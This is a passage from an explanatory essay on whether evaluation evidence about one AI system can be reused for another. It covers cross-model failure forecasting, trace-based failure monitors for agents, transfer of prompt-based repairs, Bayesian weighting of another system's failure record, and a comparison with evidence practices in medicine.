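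Predicting that the left-out model would fail wherever most others did gave an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.88 when the prediction followed the most similar model's failures. When the forecast used the five most similar models, the AUC was 1.00 for GPT-4o-mini but 0.51, about as good as guessing, for Yi-34B. Twelve of the 18 models had no results on three of the six benchmarks, and Saban attributes the poor forecasts for older models to such gaps. An evaluator also needs some results from the new model to tell which earlier model it resembles.

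The groups were also useful for choosing tests. Saban used 50 tasks spread across all the groups to rank a model's weaknesses. Ignoring ties, this put about 90% of pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for 50 tasks picked at random (Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.81 and 0.34). It took about 500 random tasks to do as well. This is a fairly safe use of borrowed evidence, because the evaluator still tests the new model and will notice if the forecast was wrong.

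Results from other systems can also contain measurement errors. For one kind of simulated attack on AI agents, Saban compared a language model's judgments of whether the attack had succeeded with what the agents actually did. The two success rates differed by 73 to 100 percentage points. If several developers use the same automatic judge, their results may all be wrong in the same way.

An agent's trace is a record of the steps it takes. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) turns traces into maps, where each point is a kind of step, such as searching, editing or running code, and arrows show which kinds of step follow which. The researchers estimated the probability of each step by counting how often agents took each arrow. A step with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$, so a step that agents take half the time scores 1 and one that they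 take an eighth of the time scores 3. A run's average surprise is high if the agent keeps taking unusual steps. The researchers combined this average with other features, such as the number of errors at each point, to predict which runs would fail.

They then tested whether a predictor trained on one language model's runs works on another's. On tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the predictor's mean AUC was 0.786 on other models' runs, compared with 0.877 on runs from the model it was trained on. About three-quarters of its advantage over guessing therefore carried over, probably because all four models had the same tasks, tools and instructions. A single map built from all four models' runs fitted each model perfectly, while a map built from one dataset could follow runs from another dataset for at most about half their length.

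Cho and colleagues also built a monitor that warns of failure partway through a run. For SWE-agent, a programming agent, it had an F1 score of 0.904. This score combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of failures that trigger a warning, and 1 is perfect. But 84.3% of the runs failed, so a monitor that warned on every run would have scored 0.914. A buyer who saw only the first figure would greatly overestimate the monitor.

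A predictor of failure can do worse than chance in a new setting. In *GRADE*, Zhao (2026) measured the size of agent runs in six collections by counting their steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. Within each collection, size helped to predict failure, with AUCs from 0.62 to 0.77. Zhao then trained a predictor on five collections at a time and tested it on the sixth. It worked on four of them, but did worse than chance on tau-bench and SWE-Gym, where it tended to rate successful runs as riskier than failed ones. Perhaps a long run means that the agent is stuck in some kinds of task, but that it is being thorough in others.

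Zhao also tried features that describe which earlier steps each step relied on. These features predicted failure better than chance in all six collections with the main statistical method, but worse than chance in some collections with two other methods. So whether a warning sign carries over can depend on the statistical method as well as the sign.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) applied one monitor design to four robot-control models in simulation, but trained a separate monitor on each model's own successes and failures. These monitors outperformed existing ones for all four models on a measure that rewards early warnings and penalises false alarms. Training them takes many failed runs from the robot in question, which an evaluator may not have for a new product.

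### Repairs

*Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed, 2026) tested whether a repair for one language model helps another. The researchers used four small models and four programming tasks, such as writing code and predicting whether a program will crash. They looked for questions where reasoning at length before answering changed a model's answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. They used a larger model to condense these cases into a few sentences of advice, such as to check the type of each value before deciding what the program will do. They then added the advice to the prompts of the model whose answers it was based on and of the other three.

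Advice from a model's own cases raised its accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on average. Advice from another model's cases raised it by 1.3 points on average. It helped with predicting crashes (4.4 points) and writing code (2.7 points), but lowered average accuracy on the other two tasks by 0.7 points.

Advice borrowed from another model corrected 21.3% of the receiving model's failures on questions that both models had got wrong, compared with 47.3% on questions that only the receiving model had got wrong. Questions that both models get wrong are probably harder, so any advice would correct fewer of those failures. Pairs of models with more failures in common did not clearly gain more from each other's advice. The rank correlation between overlap and gain was only 0.10.

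Both correction rates probably overstate how much the advice helped. The models answered each question once, with some randomness, so a second attempt without advice would also have corrected some wrong answers. In one task, the models had to work out what input a program had received, and they got about a third of the questions wrong. Borrowed advice corrected 30% of the shared failures and 52% of the others, which should have raised accuracy by at least about 10 points. Accuracy actually fell slightly, so the models must have made about as many new errors as they corrected. Anyone who borrows a repair therefore has to retest the cases that worked before.

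### Borrowing a failure rate

Suppose the evaluator has tested system B 200 times without a failure. Its failure rate could be zero, but it could also be one in 1,000, since a system that reliable would usually pass 200 tests. The 95% upper bound is the rate $r$ at which the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials falls to 5%:

$$(1-r)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad r\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

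If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/n, which is 1.5% for 200 trials. The bound applies only to the mix of inputs in the tests.

Now suppose that system A, an earlier product from the same company, failed 5 times in 1,000 trials. The evaluator could treat A's trials as if they were B's, ignore them, or do something in between. One method, the power prior, gives each of A's trials a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. With a weight of one-tenth, A's record counts as half a failure in 100 trials. The plausibility of each possible failure rate $r$ for B is then proportional to

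$$\big[r^{5}(1-r)^{995}\big]^{w}\,(1-r)^{200}$$

The first part comes from A and the second from B. The expression is largest at

$$\hat r=\frac{5w}{1000w+200}$$

which is the best single estimate if every rate seemed equally plausible before the trials. The table also gives 95% upper bounds on the same assumption.

| Weight on A's trials | Best estimate for B | 95% upper bound for B |
|---|---|---|
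| 1 | 0.42% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.17% | 1.3% |
| 0 | 0% | 1.5% |

Lowering the weight reduces the best estimate, because A's failures count for less, but raises the upper bound, because there is less evidence overall. Comparing the 0.17% in one row with the 1.5% in another would therefore be a mistake.

If a hospital requires the upper bound to be no higher than 1%, B passes only when A's record is given a weight of about one-half or more, so it passes at full weight and fails at one-tenth. B's own results are the same either way, so whether the hospital buys B depends only on the weight chosen.

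To justify a weight, the evaluator needs to know how much the failure rates of such systems usually differ. Let $D$ be the typical difference between two systems related as A and B are, and let $s$ be the uncertainty in A's own rate from having only 1,000 trials. As a measure of B's rate, A's rate is then uncertain by both amounts, with variance $s^2+D^2$. Giving A's trials a weight of $w$ is equivalent to a variance of $s^2/w$. The two match when

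$$w=\frac{s^2}{s^2+D^2},\qquad s^2=\frac{r_A(1-r_A)}{n_A}$$

where $r_A$ and $n_A$ are A's failure rate and number of trials. In the example, $s$ is 0.22 percentage points. If similar pairs of systems typically differ by 0.22 points, A's trials deserve a weight of one-half, and if they differ by 0.67 points, one-tenth. The formula is only approximate when failures are this rare, but it shows what kind of evidence the evaluator needs.

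The typical difference between systems also limits the value of a long record. If that difference is 0.67 percentage points, A's 1,000 trials are as informative about B's failure rate as 100 trials of B. A million trials of A with the same failure rate would be only as informative as about 111 trials of B, because the extra trials would reduce the uncertainty about A's rate but not about how much B's rate differs from it.

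An evaluator can't tell from two systems alone how much failure rates typically differ. If B had A's failure rate of 0.5%, it would have a 37% chance of no failures in 200 trials. At a fifth of that rate, the chance would be 82%, so B's lack of failures is compatible with either rate. The evaluator needs failure rates from several earlier pairs, such as successive versions of one product or rival products for one task. These rates can differ greatly. In August 2018, the error rates of five face-analysis products for darker-skinned women ranged from 1.5% to 31.4%, so one product's rate would have deserved hardly any weight in estimating another's.

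Sometimes it is easier to run more tests of B than to decide how much weight to give the evidence from A. Another 100 trials without a failure would lower the upper bound on B's failure rate to 1% from B's results alone.

### The comparison with medicine

Doctors often prescribe drugs without fully understanding how they work. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that machine learning is in a similar position, because it finds associations that no theory explains and its workings are opaque. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) develop this comparison in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* They think AI developers can learn from how medicine gathers evidence about a drug, even though results about drugs are not evidence of how reliable software is.

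Drug trials establish more than whether a molecule works. They also show at what dose, for which patients and for what outcome it works, and a doctor can use this information to judge whether the drug suits a new patient. Ratti and Zuchowski therefore distinguish a system's reliability in the setting where its developers built and tested it from its reliability in a new one. To judge the second, a user needs to know:

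- the conditions of development, including the sources of the data, the hardware and the intended users;
- how well the system performed, including for subgroups, and why the developers chose those measures;
- what the system is for, and whether its output can serve that purpose.

Whether a model is safe to use depends on the purpose. For example, one model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as unlikely to die. This was accurate in the data because hospitals had treated those patients intensively, but a hospital that used the score to decide who needed treatment could have sent them home. A second hospital could have confirmed the model's accuracy on its own records and missed the danger, because its doctors would also have treated such patients intensively.

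Ratti and Zuchowski also distinguish reasons to expect correct outputs from reasons to think developers have avoided a known failure. Lists of past incidents can provide only the second kind. If a hospital learns that a new sepsis score correctly handles missing lactate results, it has ruled out one fault but still needs evidence that the score detects sepsis.

The proposal is a philosophical argument, and Ratti and Zuchowski don't test whether fuller records lead to better predictions. The proposal also doesn't settle how similar a new setting has to be. Ladkin found the same difficulty with IEC 61508, which requires "sufficiently similar" use. The comparison with medicine is limited because a drug is the same molecule in every hospital, while a developer can change a model every month. Medicine also offers little support for using evidence about one product to judge another, since a new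 drug normally needs its own trials even if it treats the same disease as an old one.

### Questions about shared causes

A buyer or regulator who receives evidence about one system in support of another, or who hears of a failure elsewhere, can ask:

1. **What do the two systems share?** The answer should name the base model, the training data, the surrounding software and the version of each. Buyers can make this disclosure a condition of the contract.
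2. **What caused the earlier failure, and who has looked for that cause here?** A different model is no reassurance if both learned from the same flawed records, as rival sepsis scores could.
3. **Has anyone run both systems on the same inputs?** Different brand names prove little, as the near-identical errors of Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 showed.
4. **Did the old record come from similar inputs, and did its owner count failures in the same way?**
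5. **How much have failure rates differed between earlier pairs of systems related like these two?** A supplier that wants credit for an old record should provide these figures. The evaluator should choose the weight before she sees the results, so that she can't adjust it until the product passes.
6. **Has anyone tested the borrowed monitor or repair on this system?** For a monitor, the supplier should show that it does better than a warning on every run. For a repair, the supplier should also report which correct answers became wrong.
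7. **Who will tell us if a shared component fails somewhere else?** If two hospitals use scores built on the same model, the second should hear of a dangerous fault as soon as the first has found it, and not when its own patients begin to be missed.
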